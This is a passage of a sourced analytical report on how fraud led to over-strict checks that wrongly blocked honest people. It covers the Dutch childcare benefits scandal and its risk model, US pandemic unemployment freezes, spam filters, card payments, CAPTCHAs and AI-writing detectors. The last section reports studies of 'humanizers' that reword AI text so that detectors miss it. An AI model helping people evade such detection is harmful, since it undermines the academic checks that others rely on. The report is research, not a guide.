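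A later review of a sample found that 94% of the labels were unjustified by the standards of 2020. That figure includes cases in which the office had recorded or explained its reasons badly, so it isn't the share of people who were innocent. But if the office couldn't say why it had called someone a fraudster, it had little basis for denying them an affordable payment plan.

### What the risk model did

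The risk-classification model was the automated part of this gate. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), it scored applications for childcare benefit by their risk of being inaccurate. It learned from past applications that the office had marked as correct or incorrect, using several dozen indicators. Its score did not distinguish lies from mistakes, although the government presented the model as a measure against organised fraud.

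*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), an official study of the model's effects, describes what followed a high score:

1. Every month from April 2013 to November 2019, just before the monthly payments, the model scored new applications and changes to existing ones for rent and childcare benefits.
2. Staff received the applications with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International, they did not see why an application had scored highly.
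3. New applicants had to wait for their money during the check. People who had asked for a change kept receiving the old amount.
4. Staff could ask for documents, and they decided whether to approve, change or stop the benefit.

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In *Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty found that people without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores, and called this racial profiling. In July 2020 the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and that it had lasted from March 2016 to October 2018 at least. In December 2021 the authority imposed fines of €2.75 million, partly for this and partly because the office had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities.

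A government analysis in 2022 found that another indicator, based on citizen service numbers, also had a discriminatory effect, so removing the nationality indicator would not have solved the problem. The people the model selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality. The training data may have made this worse. In February 2014 the fraud team decided to use CAF's files to help select risky claims, so suspicions about whole groups of parents could influence whom the office checked next.

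The model selected almost 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit. That is roughly 325 childcare cases a month, while about 583,000 households receive the benefit. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the selected cases. This rate isn't a reliable measure of the model's precision, because the same strict rules determined what counted as an error, and many people had simply not replied.

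The official study tried to find out whether staff treated people more harshly after the model had selected them. Its researchers compared 600 childcare files chosen by the model with 600 that the office had checked because the benefit was high.

| Childcare files | Chosen by the model | Chosen for a high benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Office asked for information | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
| No reply, or an incomplete one | 221 of 448 | 197 of 499 |
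| Office sent a reminder | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |

The study found no sign that staff treated people more harshly after the model selected them. It also found no information about nationality in the sampled files, so staff probably didn't discriminate on that basis when they handled these cases. But in both groups, most people who failed to reply in full got no reminder, and the office regarded both groups as high-risk. The comparison shows that the model's cases received the usual treatment, but that treatment may still have been unfair. The benefits office's own staff reviewed the files, though two outside professors checked the design and results.

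About 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people the model selected were later officially recognized as victims of the scandal. They are a small share of the tens of thousands of parents affected, and other checks may have harmed some of the 5,500. The model discriminated in choosing whom to check, which was wrong even when the check ended well. But most of the financial damage came from decisions people made under the office's rules, and many victims never had a high score.

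The office stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer. It formally abandoned the model in July 2020 because the model did not comply with privacy law.

### What the harm cost

The national ombudsman described the treatment of 232 CAF 11 families in August 2017, but ministers thought the case was isolated until 2019, when they learned that the tax authority had treated parents in other CAF cases in much the same way. *Ongekend onrecht* appeared in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) links the scandal to financial ruin for many parents and the removal of hundreds of children from their homes.

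In a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2020) five days after the committee's report, the government promised each victim at least €30,000 in compensation. At that rate, compensating about 3,200 parents costs as much as the €95 million in benefits fraud that investigators had found by 2013. Compensating the 5,500 recognised victims whom the model had selected would cost at least €165 million. Compensation covers distress as well as lost benefits, so these sums don't measure how much money the office wrongly took. But even the direct cost to the state of correcting the errors exceeded the detected fraud.

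A second parliamentary inquiry examined why the Dutch state had become so severe towards benefit claimants. The Tweede Kamer published the inquiry's report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice"), in February 2024. Van Nispen (2024), the inquiry's chair, blamed all three branches of the state. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the inquiry also criticised MPs and the press for creating hype about fraud.

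### How much of the harm did the attack cause?

This case gives some support to all four links of the claim. The gang had learned that the benefits office paid before it checked, and used false addresses to exploit this. This is a weak form of adaptation, because there were hardly any checks before payment to adapt to. The office missed the fraud, then tightened its checks and wrongly pursued many more honest people.

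The third and fourth links are less direct than they look, because the office tightened its checks on people who were unlike the attackers. Checking addresses more carefully might have stopped the gang, but asking parents for three years of childminders' timesheets would not have, because the gang was claiming rent and healthcare benefits.

The dates also limit how much the broadcast can explain. The 2010 coalition agreement already promised a harder line on benefits fraud. Uijlenbroek (2020), a former head of the tax authority, testified in *Schriftelijke verklaring van J.J.M. Uijlenbroek* that many parents got into trouble between 2010 and 2015. Eleven weeks before Brandpunt went on air, Weekers agreed that De Appelbloesem's clients should repay in full. The risk model began running in the month of the broadcast, so its designers must have started work earlier.

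The broadcast led directly to the creation of the fraud management team, which set up CAF and lowered the threshold for stopping benefits. The broadcast also gave staff a reason to distrust people. Prime Minister Mark Rutte, who chaired a ministerial committee on fraud from June 2013, conceded that the committee's emphasis on a tough approach may have made officials feel they could cross lines. The committee wrote to parliament that the government should treat mistakes differently from deliberate fraud, but the benefits office had already begun its crackdown.

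The crackdown and the all-or-nothing rule multiplied each other's effects. Suppose an agency has 300 clients who each underpaid by €100, as in the earlier example, and the office would normally check 30 of them.

| | 30 parents checked | All 300 checked |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit based on costs paid | about €2,700 in debts | about €27,000 |
| All or nothing | €300,000 | €3 million |

In this invented example, checking the whole group makes the total debt ten times as large, while the all-or-nothing rule makes it 110 times as large. The example leaves out the distress of being under suspicion, but it illustrates why nobody can assign a fixed share of the harm to the attack. Even without the gang, the rule would have ruined some parents, as it did at De Appelbloesem. Group checks would still have been unfair without the rule, but most parents who had made small mistakes would have owed small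 sums.

The all-or-nothing rule was a response to suspected fraud, which gives the claim some support. The briefing Weekers received in 2010 described many irregularities at De Appelbloesem, often deliberate, but also parents who had believed an intermediary's sales talk. An earlier attack may well explain why the office began to look at these parents, but not why it reclaimed the whole benefit, because the state advocate had already offered it a way to recover money without reclaiming the full amount.

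Stricter checks do not seem to have ended organised benefits fraud either. In July 2024 the MP Mulder asked the government about a news report that investigators had found a large new "Bulgarian fraud" network as soon as they looked again after years of quiet. State secretary Achahbar answered (Mulder and Achahbar, 2024).

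## What happened when organised fraud hit American unemployment benefits?

In 2020 organised fraudsters used stolen identities to take tens of billions of dollars in American unemployment benefits. States then froze payments to hundreds of thousands of people who turned out to be entitled to them. This case is a stronger test of the claim than the Dutch scandal, because honest people lost the same payments that the attackers were stealing. California and Michigan tightened their checks because of the attack, but many people there also waited months for their money for other reasons.

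### Why the money was easy to steal

American states run their own unemployment insurance under federal rules. They normally check a claim against payroll records, and the former employer can object to it. In March 2020 Congress added $600 a week to every recipient's benefits and created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for self-employed people and others the ordinary system didn't cover. These people had no employer who could confirm they had lost work, so states mostly took their word for it.

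People could also claim benefits for the weeks before they applied, which made the first payment large. The California State Auditor's *Employment Development Department* (2021), an audit of the agency that runs the state's unemployment benefits, describes someone who applied in August 2020 and reported being out of work since February. The department paid almost $22,000 for those 26 weeks and then could not confirm the person's identity. It had received nearly 2.4 million claims in April, about 13 times as many as a year earlier, and had begun paying people before it finished checking their eligibility.

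On 14 May 2020, the US Secret Service warned states about the unemployment fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, replying to state auditors in *Performance Audit Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), attributes most of it to a Nigerian ring called Scattered Canary. Criminals reused methods that worked. In California, more than 1,700 claims used the same address, and the state paid about $810 million on roughly 45,000 claims whose details matched people in prison or jail.

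Much of this fraud took little ingenuity, but there are signs that the attackers adapted. In September 2020 California stopped automatically paying for past weeks, so people had to request that money separately. New claims for the pandemic programme then fell sharply. *The 2022-23 Budget*, from the California Legislative Analyst's Office, credits the change with cutting fraud, while the State Auditor found a direct link possible but unproven. Three years later, when the pandemic programme had ended and a thief needed an employer to claim benefits, Michigan's unemployment agency caught fraudsters who had set up a fictitious business and claimed for dozens of nonexistent employees.

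### California's mass suspension

California relaxed its identity checks before it tightened them. The state's unemployment department normally stopped payments when it couldn't confirm a claimant's identity. From April to August 2020 it waived this safeguard on many claims because it mistakenly believed other checks would catch the frauds. Under the waiver, it paid $1 billion on almost 77,000 claims that it later considered potentially fraudulent, and $490 million on 93,000 claims from people whose identities it later confirmed. Keeping the safeguard would have held up payments to more honest people than suspected fraudsters, but the suspect claims accounted for about twice as much money.

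In late September the department told Bank of America to freeze 344,000 of the debit cards on which it paid benefits. A consultant later rated 72,000 of them as low risk. After a public outcry, the department asked the bank to unfreeze all 344,000, but the bank refused, citing its duty under federal law to prevent fraud. It wanted the department to verify each person first. By 10 December the department had verified about 7,500 people, and at that rate, verifying the low-risk accounts alone would have taken about two years.

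The largest freeze came around the end of the year. The department hired Pondera, a fraud-detection firm owned by Thomson Reuters, to score nearly 10 million claims from before October, when the state introduced a new identity check. It initially suspended 1.4 million claims, though later accounts focus on 1.1 million whose claimants had to verify their identities. The department gave them no warning and began sending notices on 6 January 2021.

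California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state's lawmakers, reported that at least 600,000 of the 1.1 million flagged claims were legitimate. The gate's precision was therefore at most 45%, and it flagged at least 6% of the honest claims it scored. The office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) adds that the legitimate claimants went several weeks without benefits while they restored their claims.

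"Legitimate" here means that the claimant confirmed their identity. A few of these claimants may have been ineligible for other reasons, but the count also leaves out honest people who never responded. In February 2021, according to the Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*, 409,000 people had verified their identities and about 454,000 had never opened the email asking them to. The department knew or suspected that 67,000 claims were fraudulent. Treating every unverified claim as fraud that month would have wrongly labelled at least 190,000 people as fraudsters.

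*Legislative Oversight of Ongoing Challenges at EDD* (California Legislative Analyst's Office, 2021) suggested that the department could have given people three weeks to verify their identities before stopping their payments. If 500,000 of the claims were fraudulent and each drew $300 a week, those three weeks would have cost $450 million. But the freeze withheld even more from the 600,000 honest claimants, if they also drew $300 a week.

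The State Auditor found that the department had never measured how accurately any of its fraud tools worked. The department therefore could not tell whether a tool mostly caught thieves or mostly delayed honest people.

### Matching faces to documents

In October 2020, California introduced an identity check from a company called ID.me. Claimants took a photo or video of themselves, and software compared it with the picture on their identity document. A thief who had bought somebody's name, birth date and Social Security number could still fail this check, because the thief's face might not match the picture.

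The old check compared what people wrote on the form with government records. It could flag a worker who gave a middle initial when their driving licence showed the full middle name, while a thief with a complete set of stolen details would match perfectly. The department sent about 40% of applications to staff for review, and a team appointed by the governor found that staff uncovered one fraud for every 500 claims they flagged.

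ID.me was probably a better detector. It let the department process more claims automatically, and new claims for the pandemic programme kept falling after the department started using it. But they had already been falling since the change to payments for past weeks, so ID.me can't have caused the whole decline.

Who failed the face check is much less clear. By February 2021, 71,000 of the people whose claims the department had suspended had given up on verifying their identities or been unable to do so. That number includes both thieves and honest people, and it doesn't separate failed face matches from lost documents or broken phones. The far larger group who never opened the email never reached the face check.

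The Legislative Analyst's Office reported another concern in 2022. ID.me had told its clients that it compared a claimant's face only with that person's document. Its chief executive then admitted that the company also searched for each face in large databases, which can reveal one person making many claims. Privacy experts warned that such searches are prone to error and racial bias. The federal tax agency cancelled its plan to use ID.me, then reinstated the plan with more safeguards.

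California also kept its old checks when it added the new one. On one day in November 2020, another tool flagged 352 claims for identity verification. The department confirmed that people flagged this way could have to prove their identity again even if they had already passed ID.me. It had not analysed whether the second check caught any fraud that the first had missed.

### Refused because nobody opened the mail

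Between the start of the pandemic and June 2021, California disqualified 3.4 million claims, about one in four, on the grounds that people had not answered its requests for information. Nearly all of these cases concerned identity documents. Some people hadn't sent them, but others had, and the department failed to process them in time. Its field offices had an average of 450 pounds of unopened mail each, and fewer than 1% of callers reached a member of staff.

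About 200,000 of these people appealed and 78% of them won, which makes about 156,000 wrongful refusals. The true number is probably much higher, but the 78% can't be applied to people who didn't appeal, because people with good cases are more likely to appeal and thieves using stolen names have little reason to.

When the department estimated its losses, it counted claims as fraudulent if the claimant didn't confirm their identity. It suspected $1.3 billion of fraud in California's ordinary unemployment programme, but the Legislative Analyst's Office thought the true figure could be as low as $100 million. Many of these claimants had already used up their benefits and had little reason to log in again. Others may have given up after repeatedly trying to send documents.

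### Michigan turns its filters off

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud before 2015. In April 2020, it switched off many of its fraud filters because it was concerned they were flagging too many legitimate claims. Claims peaked that spring at more than 388,000 in a week, up from about 5,000 a week before the pandemic.

Michigan weakened several safeguards besides the filters. The table is based on the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA releases report on potential fraud exposure* (2020), which summarises a review by the consultancy Deloitte.

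| How the agency weakened its checks | When it reversed the change |
|---|---|
| A programming error let it pay some claims before screening them | 19 May 2020 |
| It switched off many fraud filters | 22 May |
| It moved investigators to claims processing | Partly on 22 May |
| It let people claim ordinary benefits for past weeks | 11 June |
| It let people verify their identity by phone | 28 July |
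| It stopped giving employers ten working days to dispute a claim | 24 September |

Bridge Michigan reported that the agency paid an estimated $2.8 billion on claims that probably came from impostors and another $5.7 billion on claims from people who had probably lied about their circumstances. The agency says that more than 99.54% of the impostor fraud took place in the first 90 days of the pandemic, and that impostors received 0.46% of the benefits paid between October 2020 and September 2021. The two percentages measure different things but add up to exactly 100, so one of them may be a mistake.

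In late May the agency stopped payments on 340,000 claims it was already paying and held another 300,000 it had not yet paid. Jeff Donofrio, the state's labour director, told Deadline Detroit that "we cast a wide net" and that many of the people caught in it were legitimate claimants. One of them, Meyette, complained in Bridge Michigan on June 12 that the state seemed to be "blindly reaching in".

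By 19 June the agency had cleared more than 200,000 of the 340,000, or about 59%, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Michigan UIA clears majority of accounts flagged for further identity verification* (2020). If everyone it cleared was honest, at most 41% of the flags were correct, but some may not have been honest. In a letter responding to Deloitte's findings, the State of Michigan (2020) estimated that checking all 640,000 claims by hand would take at least a year. To avoid that delay, the agency temporarily made the identity check easier to pass, for impostors as well as honest claimants.

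### The cases nobody has counted

Michigan's auditors later examined the agency's fraud work from January 2020 to December 2022. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Unemployment agency undercalculated penalties for fraud* says that the agency recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations and had closed 72.7% of them by 8 December 2022. It also reports about 800,000 open cases, but closing 72.7% of 2.1 million would leave only about 573,000 open.

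Nobody knows how many of the open cases concerned honest people. The agency had paid nothing on nearly 80% of them, or roughly 640,000. This stopped thefts where the claims were fraudulent, but any honest claimants had gone without benefits, possibly for more than two years. The closed cases don't provide an answer either, since the agency closed many of them partly by applying rules in its computer system.

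In its reply to this audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency agreed or partly agreed with most of the criticisms but objected that many concerned old problems it had already fixed. It had called an earlier audit a "rehashing" in *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023). It blamed the flood of claims, confusing federal rules and outdated software, and pointed out that politicians of both parties had urged it to pay quickly.

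The agency also reported that impostors received only $6,537 of the roughly $628 million it paid in benefits in 2022. This suggests that its checks had become very good at stopping impostors, but checks that rejected nearly everyone could produce the same result. The reply includes figures for money recovered, people charged and penalties imposed, but not for honest people whose claims the agency delayed.

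Lawmakers put more pressure on Michigan's unemployment agency over fraud. After a hearing in April 2024, Republican Tom Kunse complained that the state was "paying dead people" and hadn't gone after the money, according to WEMU's *House lawmakers hear from OAG, UIA over fifth pandemic-related unemployment audit* (2024). Being blamed more for fraud than for rejecting honest claimants can lead an institution to make its checks too strict.

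### National losses and delays

By June 2023 the inspector general of the US Department of Labor thought fraudsters had probably taken more than $76 billion nationally. That September the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, put the loss at between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic. Fraud on that scale would have justified somewhat tighter checks on claims, even if honest people suffered as a result.

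No similar national total exists for honest people whose payments states froze. The Department of Labor checks the accuracy of states' refusals, and *Workers Denied* (2025), by the workers' rights group NELP, explains how to use the results to find states that wrongly turn people away. But a claim that stays on hold has not been refused, so these checks can miss it.

California's records allow a rough comparison with an earlier recession. In normal times, 15% to 20% of applicants there wait more than three weeks for their first payment. The share rose to about 25% during the recession that began in December 2007, when identity theft was rare in unemployment insurance, and to between 30% and 50% during the pandemic. The difference between the two recessions is an upper limit on what the attack could plausibly explain. Its true effect was probably smaller, because the early pandemic brought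 five times as many claims as the worst weeks of the previous recession.

### Did the attack cause the wrongful freezes?

Michigan provides the best evidence that fraud led to honest claimants being blocked. The agency had turned its filters off because they flagged honest people. It turned them back on eight days after the Secret Service warning, and the mass freeze followed within days. Staff shortages and old software don't explain that timing, because the agency had both throughout April, when it was weakening its checks.

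The programming error made the attack more successful by letting criminals collect money before the filters had screened their claims. The lack of staff then turned a brief check into a long wait for honest people. Julia Dale, who in 2021 became the agency's eleventh director in eleven years, also blamed frequent changes of leadership.

Most of the changes in the table restored rules that Michigan had dropped a few weeks earlier, so its checks went from strict to loose and back to strict, rather than getting stricter with each attack. But the agency also added new filters, and freezing hundreds of thousands of claims it was already paying went well beyond restoring the old rules.

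In California, the attack explains the mass suspension much better than it explains the backlog. The suspension targeted claims from the months when fraud was worst, and the department ordered it shortly after nine district attorneys publicised fraud in prisoners' names. Henderson of California Black Media quotes the Legislative Analyst's Office as saying that the state was under "incredible pressure" to cut fraud, and that it took some effective steps and others that delayed eligible workers.

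The backlog peaked at 1.7 million claims in September 2020, before the department had frozen any cards or hired Pondera. It came mostly from sending 24,000 claims a day to staff who could handle 2,000. The department had been reviewing 40% of applications since long before the pandemic, and judges had been overturning about half of the appealed decisions since at least 2014. The governor's team blamed "a culture of allowing fear of fraud to trump all other considerations". These attackers did not cause that fear, and the reviews it led to did little to stop them.

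California's ordinary programme faced the same criminals in the same months but did not see the same surge in fraudulent claims. It could check claims against payroll records, which thieves couldn't easily fake. Much of the wrongful freezing in late 2020 happened because the state was trying to make up for not having such a check at the start. By then, it had to treat people it was already paying as suspects.

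In December 2021 Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, ordered the agency to use its fraud screening software consistently and not to suspend it without approval from the head of the labour department. The order would have prevented the agency's April 2020 decision to switch off the filters, which let so many impostors through, but it would also have kept the filters running on the honest claims that led to that decision.

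## How have spam filters, card payments, CAPTCHAs and AI-writing detectors fared under attack?

Unlike unemployment agencies, which met organised fraudsters suddenly during a crisis, email providers and banks have faced attackers every day for decades. They have kept spam and fraud low and seem to refuse few honest users, although most of the evidence on refusals comes from the companies themselves. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to check that visitors are human, have done much worse, because software has become better than people at solving them. AI-writing detectors now seldom flag purely human writing, but they often flag people who used AI only to polish their own work, and cheats can easily evade detection.

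### Spam filters

Spammers change their wording as soon as a filter learns to recognise it. They swap letters for lookalike characters and write what Google called "sneaky spam", which could pass for wanted mail. A filter that read only the words would have to let more of this spam through or block more honest messages.

Email providers avoided this by adding evidence that is harder to fake. Netcore Cloud's *Evolution of Gmail Spam Filters* lists three standards for checking where a message came from. SPF lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send its mail, DKIM adds a cryptographic signature, and DMARC specifies what the receiving provider should do with mail that fails these checks. Providers also track each sender's reputation. Users supply much of the evidence, since marking messages as spam or not spam helps train Gmail's filter, according to SecurityWeek. Gmail also adapts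 to individual habits, so it can deliver a newsletter to one person and filter it out for another, according to HotHardware's *Google Boots Up AI Neural Network*.

If half of all incoming mail is spam, and an electricity bill marked "urgent" uses wording 20 times as common in spam as in wanted mail, there is a 95% chance that the bill is spam based on its wording alone. But its signature shows that it came from a real electricity company, and messages with that signature and record are 1,000 times as common in wanted mail as in spam. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the chance falls to about 2%. The email provider can therefore deliver this bill and reject the same wording from an unknown sender without changing its spam threshold.

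Google (2007) reported that fewer unwanted messages were reaching Gmail inboxes even though spammers were sending more. In July 2015 (eWeek, *Google Taps Neural Network Tech to Bolster Anti-Spam Efforts*, 2015), a Gmail product manager wrote that less than 0.1% of the mail in an average inbox was spam. He put the false positive rate at 0.05%, according to TechRadar's *Google is building the ultimate spam-killing AI*. At that rate, someone who gets 40 wanted messages a day would lose about seven a year to the spam folder. Google later replaced the part of the filter that processes text, partly to defeat lookalike characters, and said that the change caught 38% more spam while also cutting false positives by 19%.

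Google measured all of this itself, and false positives in email are easy to miss. The Gmail employee who wrote the 2007 post had stopped looking in the spam folder years earlier, and someone who never looks there can't report a mistake. But the folder makes most mistakes easy to fix, because a person expecting a message can find it there in seconds.

Honest organisations that send a lot of mail bear more of the burden. Leave Me Alone, a company that sells inbox-cleaning software, says Google advises senders to keep their spam rate below 0.1% and to avoid reaching 0.3%. If a charity's newsletter reaches 5,000 inboxes, five complaints take it to the first limit and 15 to the second. Since 2015 Google has offered these senders feedback through its Postmaster Tools service.

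### Card payments

A false decline is a legitimate card payment that a bank or shop refuses because it looks like fraud. The shop loses a sale and the bank loses a fee. The bank may also lose later business, because many shoppers switch to another bank's card, according to Bizcommunity. The bank or the shop also usually bears the loss when a fraudulent payment goes through, depending on the rules and on how they checked the customer.

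Banks can also use a step-up check instead of refusing a doubtful payment. They ask the customer for more proof, such as a code sent to their phone. Suppose a bank flags 1,000 payments, of which 200 are fraudulent. Refusing them all would turn away 800 honest customers. If the bank asks for a code instead, and 95% of honest customers and 5% of thieves can supply it, the bank turns away 40 honest customers and lets through 10 frauds.

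European law made such checks, called strong customer authentication, standard for many online payments. Customers have to provide two of three kinds of proof: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). Banks whose fraud rates stay low enough can skip the check on payments they consider low-risk.

Fraud on cards used online or by phone fell by 12% after the change, according to the European Central Bank's press release *Card fraud in Europe declines significantly* (2023). In 2021, all card fraud was 0.028% of the value of card payments, the lowest share since the bank began collecting figures. Central Banking's *Customer verifications have slashed fraud across Europe* reports on a later official study, which found less fraud in payments that had passed the check. Card fraud was ten times higher when the other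 party was outside the European Economic Area, where the rules may not apply. That comparison probably overstates the benefit of the check, because international payments may be riskier for other reasons.

Fraudsters have since got around the check by persuading customers to make the payment themselves. A customer who believes a caller works for the bank will type in the code, and the check will succeed because the customer is real. According to a European Banking Authority press release, EBA (2025), this kind of fraud is increasing and needs new defences. The release puts total payment fraud at €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023, but still only about 0.002% of the value of all transactions. That share isn't comparable with the 0.028% for cards, because the joint EBA and ECB report also covers bank transfers, direct debits, cash withdrawals and electronic money.

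These official figures count fraud, whereas the well-known estimates of false declines come from consultancies and payment companies. The consultancy CMSPI estimated that false declines cost European retailers more than €20 billion a year in online sales even before the new checks, according to The Paypers. But a shop loses only its profit on a lost sale, and some shoppers pay another way. Trustly, a payment company, cites an estimate that false declines in Britain, the United States, France and Germany grew from $21.1 billion in 2019 to $50.7 billion in 2022, and blames rising card fraud. That explanation looks weak, at least in Europe, where the European Central Bank recorded falling card fraud for much of that period. Growth in online shopping would have raised the total even if banks had refused the same share of payments.

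Other industry figures suggest a modest rate. PYMNTS reports that 11% of American firms' online payments fail. Ethoca's *PSD2 and false declines* attributes 9.4% of declines to fraud and 44.4% to insufficient funds. Multiplying 11% by 9.4% gives about 1% of online payments refused because of fraud, including correct refusals. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different samples and from companies with a commercial interest.

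Ethoca also describes how dishonest customers can make a bank's fraud detector stricter for honest ones. Some cardholders make a purchase, then tell the bank they didn't, so the detector learns from a normal payment labelled as fraud. Ethoca doesn't report how often this leads to false declines.

### CAPTCHAs

The first CAPTCHAs asked people to type out distorted letters. By 2014 automated tools could read them with over 99% accuracy, and bot operators could also pay workers in "CAPTCHA farms" to solve them. Websites moved on to picture puzzles, sliders and small games. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared their results with those of the fastest attacks in published research.

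| Type of CAPTCHA | People's time | People's accuracy | Bots' time | Bots' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 seconds | 50–84% | under 1 second | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15–26 seconds | 81% | 17.5 seconds | 85% |
| hCAPTCHA pictures | 18–32 seconds | 71–81% | 14.9 seconds | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 seconds | not available | 5.3 seconds | 96% |
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 seconds | 71–85% | 1.4 seconds | 100% |

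The table is somewhat unfair to people. The researchers had no answer key for distorted text, so they measured how often people shown the same image agreed. Agreement averaged 65%, or 85% ignoring capitalization. The checkbox figures match the share of people Google let through without a picture puzzle, so they don't measure skill. Even so, bots were clearly better at distorted text and much faster at sliders.

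The results for hCAPTCHA, a picture puzzle with adjustable difficulty, closely fit the claim about gates. People got 81.4% right on the easy setting and 70.6% on the difficult one, so the harder setting raised their failure rate from about 19% to 29%. Bots had reached 98% accuracy in earlier research, though perhaps not on the difficult setting. At these rates, hCAPTCHA rejects a larger share of people than of bots. People can usually try again, so most failures delay them rather than shut them out.

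In a follow-up study by Searles and colleagues, 174 of the 574 people who started (30%) left before the end. They had to solve ten CAPTCHAs for a small payment, and no group did the same tasks without CAPTCHAs, so 30% isn't the share of customers that a website would lose. Solving time rose with age, by an average of 0.09 seconds per year. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), which followed more than 3,600 users of one version of reCAPTCHA for 13 months, concluded that websites should stop using it and similar tests.

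By 2023 many websites had begun to replace puzzles with checks on behaviour. When a visitor ticks reCAPTCHA's box, Google analyses their behaviour and decides whether to show them a picture puzzle as well. Searles and colleagues found signs of CAPTCHAs that visitors never see on 12 of the 200 popular websites they inspected. These checks take less of an honest visitor's time, but the 100% in the table shows that bots could imitate the behaviour too. Honest people can also behave unusually. Users of Tor, a browser that hides the user's location, had reported seeing more CAPTCHAs and harder ones, so the researchers visited each website a second time using Tor.

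### AI-writing detectors

Early AI-writing detectors relied heavily on perplexity, a measure of how hard it is to predict the words in a text. Language models tend to choose likely words, but so do people with a limited vocabulary. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 88 by American schoolchildren. The detectors made almost no mistakes on the American essays. They wrongly flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector, according to Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

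When the researchers asked ChatGPT to improve the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. Cheats could use the same trick, since asking ChatGPT for more literary language cut the detection rate for its own admissions essays from as much as 100% to at most 13%. The detectors were therefore unfair to honest writers and easy to beat before anyone had tightened them.

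Newer detectors do much better on purely human writing. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero, a commercial detector, on essays from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged almost none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT, and it was no more likely to flag international applicants or people who had taken English tests. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested GPTZero and its competitor Pangram on 200 human texts and found no false positives, though with a sample that size the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, capped false positives at 0.5%, and only Pangram met that cap without losing accuracy.

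Results depend heavily on the detector. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) tested five other detectors on text from American federal agencies. Only one gave rewrites by current AI models a higher score than human text at least 80% of the time.

Cheats have responded with "humanizers", programs that reword AI text to look human. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested one on summaries of academic articles. The table shows their results for articles from 2013 to 2015, before ChatGPT existed.

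| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original human summary | 0% | 0% |
| Human summary with wording refined by AI | 64% | 38% |
| New summary written by AI from the article | 97% | 84% |
| AI versions after the humanizer | 1.5% | 4% |

People who openly let AI refine their wording are therefore much more likely to be flagged than cheats who use a humanizer. In the second row, however, the AI did more than correct grammar, and some universities would forbid that much help. The researchers also didn't check whether the humanized text was still accurate. A humanizer can change a number or drop a name, which a teacher might notice.

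Tech & Learning's *Some AI Detection Tools Work Well, Others Fail, Says New Research* reported that Pangram had held up against humanizers in Jabarian and Imas's study a year earlier. Humanizers may have improved since then, or the two studies may have tested different kinds of text and tools.

A stricter threshold would do little against humanizers. Pangram scores text from 0 to 1, and the researchers flagged anything at 0.5 or above, but humanized versions of recent summaries averaged 0.03 to 0.04. A threshold low enough to catch them would probably also flag many honest writers.

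Detector companies have mostly responded by retraining their models. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) describes a Pangram model trained on humanized text. Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check student work, added a feature in August 2025 that looks for traces left by humanizers. This makes its detector stricter, but Turnitin says it aims to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of human-written documents and accepts that it will miss some AI text as a result. It tests each update on more than 700,000 papers written before ChatGPT, and it doesn't display scores from 1% to 19%.

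Plagiarism Today's *Turnitin Launches Anti-AI Humanizer Feature* (2025) noted that the 1% figure still needed independent verification. Old papers also can't show how the detector treats honest students who use today's AI tools to correct their grammar.

### How students came to be accused

Even a low error rate affects many students at a large university. Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's AI detector, and Bill Davis, a vice provost, explained why in a memo to instructors, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026). The university had checked 148,547 pieces of work in autumn 2024, so a 1% error rate would mean about 1,485 false flags. The true number would be lower if many of the students had used AI, because only human work can be falsely flagged.

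The memo also reports that in 33% of the university's hearings about AI use between 2023 and 2025, the student was cleared because the only evidence was a detector's result. Some of these students may have cheated, but instructors were clearly treating a score as proof, although Turnitin tells them not to. According to Mondaq, Adelphi University in New York found a student guilty of misconduct after a Turnitin score of 100%, and the student sued successfully.

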